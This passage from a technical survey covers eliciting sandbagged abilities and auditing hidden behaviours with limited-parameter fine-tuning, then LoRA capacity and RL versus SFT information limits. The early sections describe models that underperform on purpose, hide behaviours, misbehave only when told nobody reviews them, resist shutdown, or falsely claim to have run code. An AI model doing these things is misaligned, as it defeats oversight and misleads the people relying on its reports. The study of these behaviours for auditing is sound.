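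Fine-tuning can still do worse than a prompt. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, retested both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. For the models built from a Mistral base model, the accuracies were:

| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 57.0% | 60.8% |
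| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| SFT with a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| SFT of all parameters | 28.2% | 58.4% |

On the password-locked model, fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs. Fine-tuning may have done badly because Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for questions of this type. A few words at the start of the answer revealed more of the model's ability than fine-tuning did. A failed fine-tune is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing.

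### Gains in models with nothing to hide

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested two password-locked Llama models with 70 billion parameters alongside models that hid nothing. Training on one correct demonstration of a task recovered all the hidden performance in both locked models. However, a large gain from one example doesn't prove that anyone hid the ability.

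But some of the other models improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. Several reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Training raised one locked model's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training must have done more than undo the lock. The team looking for the locked models had this method available but classified only two of five models correctly.

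These experiments show that a hidden ability can take very little training to recover. To show that recovering an ability takes less training than teaching it from scratch, researchers also need to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability.

### Limited-parameter fine-tuning

Kane and colleagues make that comparison the basis of their method, limited-parameter fine-tuning (LPF). They study tendencies more than abilities. Almost any assistant can flatter a user on request, but some may already do it unasked in circumstances that a tester hasn't thought of. The method has four steps:

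1. Collect a few hundred examples of an assistant blatantly showing the suspected behaviour.
2. Train the model on them with SFT, usually for 100 steps, updating only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters.
3. Have another model grade the trained model's answers to new prompts for how strongly they show the behaviour.
4. Repeat the training with all the trainable parameters, and compare the two scores.

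The comparison gives what Kane and colleagues call recovered elicitability:

recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all trainable parameters

They then run the same procedure on a control model that shouldn't have the behaviour, or on the same model with a control behaviour. A model that already has the suspected behaviour should recover more of it than the control does at the same p.

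| Model tested | Suspected behaviour | Control | Examples | Fractions that separated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five versions of Qwen3-8B | A different fault in each | Five versions without the fault | 450 | 3–10% for most, 10–50% for laziness |
| Seven AuditBench models | A different one in each | Qwen3-14B | 200 | Most clearly 10–20% |
| Gemma3-27b | Apparent distress | Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B | 450 | 15–25% |
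| Gemma3-27b | Apparent distress | Answering in Greek, mentioning birds | 450 | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Claiming to have run code | Angry outbursts, recommending hard drugs | 500 | 5% |

The fractions in the first row may not be comparable with the rest. Kane and colleagues describe the first row's fractions as shares of all the model's parameters and the other rows' as shares of a LoRA adapter. Their abstract, however, describes every fraction as a share of an adapter.

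Kane and colleagues trained five Qwen3-8B models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review their answers. The faults were flattering bad reasoning, staying silent about obvious risks, being lazy, resisting shutdown and giving impulsive advice. Each model had a control that was given the same kinds of prompt but always behaved well.

Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish the models from their controls, but that test graded answers on whether they admitted, described or explained the fault. A tester who tried a system prompt about unreviewed answers would have seen the fault itself. LPF distinguished the model from its control in all five pairs without using that trigger.

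The researchers also trained each faulty model on the examples for all five faults, updating 5% of the parameters. Four of the models recovered nearly all of their own fault and much less of the others, so the faulty models were probably not just easier to corrupt in general. No model learned laziness well, including the one that already had it.

**AuditBench.** The next seven models came from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not admit to when asked. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of them and kept the seven that clearly showed their behaviour when triggered. LPF separated all seven from Qwen3-14B, but it might have done worse on the six left out.

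The training examples in this experiment only resembled the hidden behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and its examples showed an assistant dismissing safety reviews and urging rapid deployment. Another cheated on impossible programming tasks, and its examples showed an assistant recommending a forbidden answer archive.

Qwen3-14B was a weaker control than the one in the first experiment, because it hadn't had the extra training that gave the AuditBench models their behaviours. That training may have made the models easier to change, whichever hidden behaviour it gave them, and this could explain some of the difference.

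The most convincing test used a behaviour that nobody had deliberately put into the model. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find prompts that make models behave strangely. According to Kane and colleagues, the search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not. In about a million attempts, it found none that made the model lash out at the user, and in about 920,000, none that made the model recommend hard drugs.

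Before LPF, the model scored at most 1 out of 100 for each behaviour on the test prompts. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, recovered elicitability was 0.64 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.78) for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both controls, angry outbursts and drug recommendations. Angry outbursts first appeared with 10% of the parameters trained, when their recovered elicitability was 0.24, and drug recommendations with 15%, when theirs was 0.11.

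LPF's result therefore matched the search's, but the difference could have other causes. An answer that falsely claims to have run code can look much like an ordinary helpful answer, while the two control behaviours are far from how an assistant normally writes. Safety training may also have made the controls harder to train in. One model wrote the examples of false claims and another wrote the examples for both controls, so the datasets may differ in how easy they are to learn. Control behaviours that match the suspected one in tone and harmfulness would make a stronger test.

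### Why the fraction has to be in the middle

Comparing a model suspected of already having a behaviour with a control reveals a difference only when the training is enough to teach the behaviour to one but not the other. If training changes too few parameters, neither model learns the behaviour. If it changes all of them, a few hundred blatant examples are enough to teach both.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that training 5% of the parameters recovers half the behaviour in a model that has it, and that the control needs 25% to get as far. If both follow an S-shaped curve of the kind that fits the results on latent capabilities, with a steepness of k = 2, the recovered shares are:

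| Parameters trained | Model with the behaviour | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 1 point |
| 11% | 83% | 16% | 67 points |
| 100% | 100% | 94% | 6 points |

The best fraction depends on the behaviour, as the laziness result shows, so an auditor has to try several. The more fractions the auditor tries, the more likely it is that a difference will appear by luck.

### Two figures for Gemma

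*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) reports that Gemma3-27b often writes as if in distress when a user keeps rejecting its answers. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of its responses showed strong frustration, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Training on just 280 pairs of answers, each with a calm answer marked as better than a frustrated one, cut the share of highly frustrated responses across all the paper's tests from 35% to 0.3%.

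Kane and colleagues give two different figures for how much of an adapter has to be trained to bring out Gemma's distress: 15–25% in their comparison of Gemma with other models, and 5% in their comparison of distress with other behaviours. The figures should agree, because both experiments used Gemma with the same distress examples and training settings.

The scores from the second experiment explain part of the gap:

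| Adapter parameters trained | Distress score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 5% | 35 |
| 10–25% | 42–51 |
| 100%, after 100 steps | 39 |
| 100%, at its peak after 20 steps | 61 |

At 5%, recovered elicitability is 35/39, or about 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 1.27. This interval is compatible with both full recovery and a large shortfall. Requiring a match with full training would rule out 5% and allow 10%, but no obvious rule gives 15%. Random variation between runs may account for the rest. The evidence supports only a range of about 5–25%.

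The ratio also makes the result at 5% look better than it is, because it includes Gemma's starting score. With no training, the ratio would already be 15/39, or 0.38. Subtracting the starting score gives a gap recovered of 83%, and measuring against the peak of 61 instead of the final 39 lowers that to 43%. The comparison with the control behaviours doesn't depend on these choices. At 5%, the distress score rose by 20 points, while the scores for Greek and for birds stayed below 1.

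Greek is a useful control because Gemma can presumably answer in Greek when asked, so training it to do so unasked is also elicitation. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to separate abilities a model has from those it lacks, but LPF seems to measure how close a behaviour is to what the model already does without being asked.

### Why LPF needs so many parameters

In other experiments, far smaller updates were enough. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap on some tasks, and TinyLoRA improved mathematics scores by training only 13. A rank-32 adapter like the one Kane and colleagues used has roughly 230 million parameters in a model with Gemma's dimensions, so 5% of it is more than 11 million. Kane and colleagues do not explain the difference, so what follows is inference.

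Lack of storage is unlikely to be the reason. If the 450 examples average 500 tokens at 1 bit each, they contain about 225,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 11 million parameters could hold about 100 times as much, yet Gemma still hadn't started answering in Greek at that size.

The length of training is a more likely reason. Each Gemma run used a learning rate of 0.0001 and lasted 100 steps, whatever fraction of the parameters was trained. With Adam, the most common type of training algorithm, a parameter typically moves by no more than about the learning rate in each step, so it would move by at most about 0.01 over the whole run. Training 5% of the parameters would then have very roughly 5% of the effect of training all of them. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, tuned TinyLoRA's learning rate separately for each update size. Kane and colleagues could test this explanation by repeating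 their smallest updates with higher learning rates or more steps.

The training method probably also matters, since LPF uses SFT and TinyLoRA did best with RL. Morris and colleagues found that SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters, and they argue that a model has to absorb many more bits to perform well with SFT than with RL.

The tasks also differ. Fixing the answer format can raise a mathematics score, but LPF requires a new manner throughout each answer. Kane and colleagues also looked for the fraction that best separates two models, which can be much larger than the smallest update that produces the behaviour.

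### What an auditor would still need

An auditor using LPF doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but has to guess the behaviour and supply examples of it, so a fault that nobody thinks of would go untested. The AuditBench results show that the examples can differ from the hidden behaviour, but they don't show how large the difference can be. A positive result also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the auditor still wouldn't know when the behaviour appears in normal use.

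The scores mean little without controls, but a control model that lacks the behaviour may not exist, and the auditor may wrongly assume that a control behaviour is absent. Each extra behaviour, fraction and control also adds training runs. The experiments on Qwen3-8B took 993 runs and about 291 hours on a high-end chip.

Kane and colleagues did not compare LPF with other methods in a realistic audit, and they did not report rates of false alarms or missed behaviours. In nearly all their tests, they knew or had good reason to believe which model or behaviour should come out ahead. A blind test that included some models with no hidden behaviour would be more informative.

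Gemma 4 would be a useful model to test. In *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma*, Dhoot and Shah tried several ways to provoke the frustration seen in Gemma 3, but none worked. The newer model may have lost the tendency, or may still have it but show it only under conditions they didn't try. If LPF brought out distress in Gemma 4 at a fraction too small to bring out well-matched controls, that would favour the second explanation.

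## How much can an update store, and does reinforcement learning use less of it?

A LoRA adapter can store roughly 2 to 3.4 bits of arbitrary data per trained parameter, somewhat less than a whole model can. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model therefore has room for millions of bits. Reinforcement learning (RL) should need less room than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because it learns from one score per answer instead of from every token. In direct comparisons, RL does store less about its training examples. But learning from one score per answer doesn't explain why the very smallest updates work, and RL can take a lot of compute even when it stores few bits.

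### Measuring capacity with random tokens

Ordinary text is a poor test of storage, because a model can predict a sentence well either by having memorised it or by knowing the language. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out the second explanation by training models on random tokens. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely ones, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. No sequence helped to predict another. If a trained model can encode one of its training sequences in 100 bits, the other 604 must be stored in its parameters:

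bits stored = 704 − code length of the sequence under the trained model

The researchers added this up over all the training sequences, then repeated the training with more sequences until the total stopped rising. The highest total is the model's capacity.

In experiments on small models trained from scratch, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity grew almost in proportion to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Each model trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences. At that capacity, a model with a million parameters could memorise about 5,100 of the sequences. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision added little capacity. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might let the models store more.

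Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter is for facts. They trained models on invented biographies, with each detail drawn at random from a list of known length. A birth date, for example, had 67,200 possibilities, so it carried about 16 bits. The models reached 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

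Irrelevant text also used up storage capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter do not hold in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar test with random labels and another family of small models.

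### How much fits in an adapter

An adapter might store less per parameter than a whole model because it can act only through a frozen network. It also has to undo the network's bias towards real language before the test would measure any stored information. Because of this bias, one small model pretrained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits to encode a random sequence that contains only 704.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, ran the random-token test on adapters for this model, which has 2.2 million parameters. They trained for up to 256,000 steps, with 512 sequences in each:

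| Trained part | Trained parameters | Bits per parameter, 16,000 steps | Bits per parameter, 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.40 |
| Rank-3 adapter | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.99 |
| Rank-1 adapter | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.39 |
| Rank-8 adapter on attention matrices only | 37,000 | 1.35 | 2.03 |
| 190 vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

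Capacity measured after short training is too low. When training ended, the adapters were still gaining 2 to 7% with each doubling of training time, so the true limits are probably a little higher.

Rank-1 adapters on larger models gave similar results. One for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 2.0 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, and one for Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.5 after 64,000. If the same holds for an 8-billion-parameter model, the hypothetical French adapter with 3 million parameters could hold 6 to 7.5 million bits. The study did not test adapters on any model larger than Qwen2.5-1.5B.

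The amount of random data an adapter can memorise depends little on what the frozen model has learned. An adapter on a randomly initialised network at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output scores were too small to make any token probable. Tan and colleagues then added a single trainable number that scaled those scores, and the figure rose to 3.23. An adapter on the pretrained model stored 2.96 with the same addition. Because capacity measures only how much data an adapter can store, it can't show how easily the adapter will bring out an ability the model already has.

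### When a dataset is too big for the adapter

The rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 550,000 parameters, shows what happens as random data fill the available space. After 16,000 steps, it had stored:

| Sequences | Bits in the data | Share stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.56 million | 98% | 1.01 |
| 1,600 | 1.13 million | 93% | 1.91 |
| 3,200 | 2.25 million | 54% | 2.22 |
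| 6,400 | 4.51 million | 0% | 0.00 |

The zero in the last row is partly due to how the test scores sequences. This model began at 1,068 bits per sequence, and the test counts nothing for a sequence until its code length falls below 704 bits. An overloaded adapter could have shortened the code for every sequence somewhat and still scored zero.

The failure is more gradual with real text. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models for one pass through two large SFT datasets, with adapters of rank 1 to 512 and a range of learning rates for each. High-rank adapters learned as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank ones kept up at first and then fell behind, and the lower the rank, the earlier this tended to happen. Their loss kept falling, but each further improvement took more training.

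Adapters did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, which is consistent with the capacity figures. For example, a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model could store all of the roughly 4.7 million bits in the s1 examples, though it doesn't need to memorise every word.

LoRA can also fall short of full fine-tuning when the adapter isn't full. In some experiments, it did worse when each training step used a large batch of examples, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines thinks this happens because LoRA builds its update from a product of two matrices, which can be harder to train.

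### One score per answer

RL for language models mostly uses policy-gradient methods. The model generates an answer, and the algorithm computes which parameter changes would make that answer more likely. It then multiplies those changes by the advantage, a number that is positive if the answer scored better than expected and negative if it scored worse. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version, the model generates several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage depends on how its score compares with the group's average.

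Thinking Machines use this structure to derive an upper limit on how much such a method can learn from an answer. The direction of the parameter changes depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, both of which exist before the answer is scored. Only the advantage depends on the score, so the update can carry no more information about the scorer than the score does, which is at most one bit if answers are marked right or wrong. In SFT, every token of an example answer can supply information.

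One bit is the maximum, and an answer supplies that much only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per answer is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |
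| 0% | 0 | never |

At a 1% success rate, a correct answer carries 6.6 bits because it is rare, while each failure carries about 0.014 bits. A hundred answers, one of them correct, therefore supply about 8 bits in total, or an average of 0.08 bits per answer. The average is the same at a 99% success rate.

In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems:

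10,000 problems × 32 answers × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits the scores could supply. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 19 times as many bits as the scores could supply. If the success rate stayed at 1%, the scores would supply only about 26,000 bits. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model trained with RL on 5.3 million answers, received at most 5.3 million bits from its scores. Thinking Machines predict that a LoRA adapter could reproduce that model's results.

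The actual limit is lower than 320,000 bits, because all 32 scores for a problem come from the same entry in the answer key. If the 32 answers all end in different numbers, the scores show only which one is right, or that none is. That makes 33 possibilities, or about 5 bits for the whole group, so 10,000 problems provide at most about 50,000 bits.

The scores also limit how long a description of the trained model needs to be. Someone with the original model, the problems, the training script and its random seed could repeat the run exactly using the list of scores, which takes up at most 40 kilobytes. That limit doesn't depend on how many parameters the training changed.

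Thinking Machines' experimental results matched the argument's prediction. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining included data meant to improve its mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. On a larger and harder set of problems, Qwen3-8B also learned at nearly the same pace with full fine-tuning and with adapters of different sizes.

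### What SFT and RL store about their examples

Those results show that a small adapter is large enough for RL, but not how much it stores. Tan and colleagues measured this by training a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, separately with SFT and GRPO. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems. SFT trained on the correct sums, while GRPO sampled eight answers per problem and rewarded the correct ones.

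An adapter that has learned to add better will encode all correct sums in fewer bits, whether or not it trained on them. The researchers therefore subtracted the saving on new problems from the saving on training problems:

bits specific to the examples = bits saved on 2,000 training answers − bits saved on 2,000 unseen answers

This is almost the opposite of excess description length, which tries to count only what carries over to new cases. One of the two sets of problems might be easier to improve on, so the researchers trained control adapters on other addition problems and subtracted the controls' result.

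| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new problems (77% before training) | 93.5–96.0% | 94.0% |
| Difference in bits saved | 215 | 113 |
| Same difference for the controls | 22 | 55 |
| Bits specific to the examples | about 193 | about 57 |

So SFT stored about three times as much about its particular examples as GRPO did, at about the same accuracy. The ratio is approximate, since there were only three runs of each kind and the SFT controls varied by 36 bits. Both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity, which is more than 4 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. SFT used less than 0.01% of that for details of its examples.

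A second experiment used information that the model couldn't work out. In most of the training questions, the model had to find a detail in a record printed in the prompt. The researchers mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers were not in the prompt. These secret answers were random numbers of two or eight digits.

SFT stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60% of those in the eight-digit ones. An eight-digit secret contains 26.4 bits. SFT stored 4.5 of them when the secret appeared once in the training set and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. GRPO stored no bits from secrets of either length, although it did just as well as SFT on the ordinary questions.

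The difference arises because SFT shows the model the secret number, while GRPO can reinforce the number only after the model guesses it. The untrained model needed about 9.1 bits to encode a two-digit secret, which means it guessed correctly about once in 550 attempts. For a secret that appeared 64 times, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, of which at most ten were correct, and the code length fell by only half a bit. No sampled answer matched an eight-digit secret.

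*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) reports a similar result for text that a model reads during RL. The researchers planted random strings in documents and then checked whether the trained model gave those strings a higher probability. This test did little better than chance at detecting which models had trained on the documents, scoring 0.54 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

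RL can still store training answers, as the 57 bits in the addition experiment show. The model could already solve most of the additions, so it often produced the correct sums, and every rewarded answer contained the whole sum. The one-bit limit applies to what an answer's score reveals about the scorer, not to how strongly training can reinforce text the model already writes.

### Thirteen parameters under both methods

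With only 13 trained numbers, the gap between the methods was large. In the TinyLoRA experiments, Morris and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems:

| Trained numbers | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

By their estimate, SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to perform as well as RL. They suggest that this is because a worked solution has no labels to show which features made it correct, so SFT gives the choice of words as much weight as the arithmetic. In RL, the features that lead to correct answers keep appearing in the high-scoring attempts, while the others vary at random and tend to cancel out. A very small update would then have room for the useful features, but not for the wording as well.

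This is plausible, and it fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that junk text crowds out useful facts, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Training 13 numbers raised the score by about 3 points with RL and lowered it by 5 with SFT, measured from 88.2%, the higher of the paper's two starting scores. The SFT score may have fallen because the model learned to imitate solutions in a style that suited it less well than its own, not because 13 numbers hold too little information. Morris and colleagues note that results might change if SFT used text the model had written. Training the same 13 numbers with SFT on the model's own correct solutions would be a fairer comparison.

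The one-bit argument also can't explain why 13 numbers are enough for RL, because the run's 90,000 or so scores could have supplied far more than the 208 bits those numbers take up. Counting scores shows that a rank-1 adapter has ample room for the information in them, but it gives no reason to expect an update thousands of times smaller to work, unless the task needs very little information, as correcting the format or length of answers would.

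### Objections to the one-bit count

Thinking Machines point out that the limit comes from giving each answer a single score at the end, not from RL in general. Grading partial success or checking every step could add information. Other kinds of RL train a model to predict what will happen in its environment, so the model can learn from everything it observes.

The comparison also overstates SFT's advantage, because it counts every bit in a solution, whether useful or not. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and someone shows it one of those correct solutions. In a simplified picture, this narrows the model's possible answers to the best hundredth, which takes 6.6 bits. The solution might contain hundreds more bits, but they only record which of many correct solutions it is. An RL attempt at the same problem supplies 0.08 bits on average. The solution therefore supplies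 about 80 times as much useful information as the attempt, while a count of tokens would suggest thousands of times as much. At a success rate of 50%, a correct solution and a scored attempt each supply one useful bit.

Having enough room doesn't guarantee that training will work, either. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on about 5,400 very hard mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. That is about 43,000 scores, far fewer than the 2.7 million parameters in their rank-1 adapter. As the one-bit count predicts, larger adapters did no better. But the largest ones failed almost completely:

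| LoRA rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Thinking Machines saw no such collapse with the same model and problems from the same collection. They chose the best learning rate for each adapter size, whereas Kazakov and Javat used the same procedure for every rank. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference in results to a combination of batch size, number of training steps, learning-rate schedule and other settings.

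They also tried QuanTA, a type of adapter that can spread its changes over many more directions than LoRA with a similar number of parameters. It reached 84.0%, nearly 5 points more than the best LoRA adapter. If that difference is real (it comes from a single random seed), storage capacity can't explain it, because the rank-1 adapter could already store far more information than the scores could provide.

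The number of directions an update uses is a poor guide to how much the model has learned. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL concentrates an adapter's changes in fewer and fewer directions as training continues, while successful SFT tends to spread them out. This does not establish that RL stores less, because the paper traces much of the difference to one step in the algorithm, subtracting the group's average score. In Kazakov and Javat's experiments, the failed adapters were also highly concentrated.

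### Why few bits can be expensive

In RL, the model receives each score after writing a complete answer, one token at a time. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of information per token for most of its length. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a score, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, it receives less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that RL offers between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

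Collecting the 320,000 scores in the earlier example would take far more compute with such a model. At 10,000 tokens per answer, it would have to write 3.2 billion tokens. The SFT run in s1 processed about 24 million tokens in all, partly because a Google model had already written the reasoning.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to examine how much more computation RL needs as performance improves. RL training computation typically had to increase 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in the computation a model uses on its answers.

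Ord acknowledges that these ratios compare upper limits, and that some bits are more useful than others. For example, whether a model solved a task is always relevant to that task, but the exact wording of a hasty online comment is rarely relevant to anything. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, uses this point to reply to Ord. It argues that RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps because all the bits RL supplies concern the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text are noise for that purpose. As evidence, it says that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than RL, despite supplying far more bits per answer.

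The two positions overlap. Ord thinks RL can take a model very far in a narrow area but will add less breadth than pretraining did. The essay also says that RL can only make changes that take relatively few bits, and that it could not teach a model language from scratch. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) is more cautious about where the limit lies. It notes that RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve, but that long training can also make rare successful strategies more common. The outcome depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

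RL can still be cheap when the model is small and already solves some of the problems. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that used RL and LoRA to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. When the model almost never succeeds, developers often train it first on text that resembles the task. This text supplies many bits per token, and training on it raises the success rate enough that the scores start to carry information.

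## Do larger models need smaller updates?

Larger models can usually get close to the results of full fine-tuning with fewer trained parameters. Several experiments found that the absolute number falls, not only the share of the model that is trained. The size of the drop depends on how close the results must be. In the TinyLoRA results, a 3-billion-parameter model needed 1.3 times as many trained parameters as a 7-billion-parameter one under one cutoff, and more than 300 times as many under another. With ordinary adapters and supervised fine-tuning, the number has sometimes risen with model size.

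A fall in the share of parameters trained is weak evidence that larger models need smaller updates, because at a fixed LoRA rank the share falls automatically as the model gets wider. For a square weight matrix of width d, a rank-1 LoRA adapter trains 2d numbers, compared with d² in the matrix. Doubling the width halves the adapter's share of the parameters but doubles the adapter's size.

### Early evidence

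Aghajanyan and colleagues compared the intrinsic dimension of models from eight families on MRPC, the sentence-comparison test, again setting the target at 90% of the full score. Larger models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension, and the trend was the same on other datasets.

They also measured the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, each with two variants of the method. The large versions, which have about three times as many parameters, needed 14% to 85% fewer trained numbers in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, BERT on MRPC with the simpler variant, the large version needed 2,493 and the base version 1,861.

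The 90% rule did not give the larger models an advantage here. Every model started at about the level of guessing because its output layer was new and untrained, and a better model had to reach a higher score to pass. Differences in pretraining are a bigger problem. Aghajanyan and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain models of many sizes in the same way, which would have been the ideal experiment. RoBERTa-Base is about a third of the size of BERT-Large but needed fewer trained numbers on both tasks, so pretraining can matter more than size.

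Four months later, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, found a similar trend with another method, prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few extra vectors. These vectors go in front of every input as if they were the embeddings of additional words. The researchers tested five sizes of Google's T5 model on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks. With 100 trained vectors, the smaller models did clearly worse than with full fine-tuning, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and closed at 11 billion parameters.

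The largest model also needed fewer vectors. Most model sizes did much better with 20 vectors than with one, but the 11-billion-parameter model already did well with a single vector of 4,096 numbers.

Counting vectors exaggerates how much the update shrinks, because larger models have longer vectors. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey, reports that T5-Large stops improving at 20 vectors and a larger T5 at 5, which is about 20,000 numbers in both cases. (The survey calls the larger model T5-XL, but 5 vectors contain 20,480 numbers in the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL.) Judged by where improvement stops, the larger model needs as many numbers as the smaller one. It needs a fifth as many only if its result with one vector is good enough.

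### A minimum that rises with size

Su, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Model Scaling on Parameter-efficient Tuning*, found two thresholds that move in opposite directions. They trained any chosen number of parameters at arbitrary positions in BERT, BLOOM and T5 models of different sizes. Almost matching full fine-tuning took fewer parameters in the larger model of each family, on all three tasks they tested. Doing better than random guessing took more:

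| Model | Trained parameters needed to beat guessing |
|---|---|
| BERT-Small | 400 to 1,600 |
| BERT-Large | 800 to 3,200 |
| T5-Small | 800 to 7,900 |
| T5-XXL | 7,900 to 8,500 |

Just above this minimum, the models reached 80–90% of the full fine-tuning score. The curve therefore starts later for a larger model but rises more steeply.

For T5 and BLOOM, the guessing level was 0%, so models below the minimum were probably not giving valid answers. Lester and colleagues saw this in some mid-sized T5 models, which scored 0% on many tasks because they never produced one of the permitted labels. The minimum may therefore be the number of parameters needed to teach a model the answer format.

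The TinyLoRA experiments suggest the opposite for very small updates. Morris and colleagues report that these updates improved only the larger models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models could already solve many of the problems before fine-tuning, and each number that TinyLoRA trains changes one or more whole weight matrices along their strongest patterns. Changing a single parameter at an arbitrary position has much less effect, especially in a large network.

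### Two thresholds for TinyLoRA

Morris and colleagues conclude from models in the Qwen2.5 family that larger ones reach 95% of their full fine-tuning performance with fewer trained parameters in absolute terms. They expect the trend to continue up to models with trillions of parameters. Their average scores on six mathematics tests allow a closer check for two sizes:

| 3B: trained numbers | Score | Gap recovered | 7B: trained numbers | Score | Gap recovered |
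|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 0% | None | 40.3% | 0% |
| 16 | 37.1% | 28.8% | 13 | 50.1% | 65.8% |
| 63 | 39.9% | 47.1% | 49 | 49.6% | 62.4% |
| 252 | 45.0% | 80.4% | 196 | 53.2% | 86.6% |
| 504 | 46.1% | 87.6% | 392 | 54.4% | 94.6% |
| 8,064 | 45.2% | 81.7% | 6,272 | 53.8% | 90.6% |
| 129,024 | 46.9% | 92.8% | 100,352 | 54.6% | 96.0% |
| All | 48.0% | 100% | All | 55.2% | 100% |

One way to set the target is at 95% of the full fine-tuning score:

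3B: 0.95 × 48.0 = 45.6

7B: 0.95 × 55.2 = 52.4

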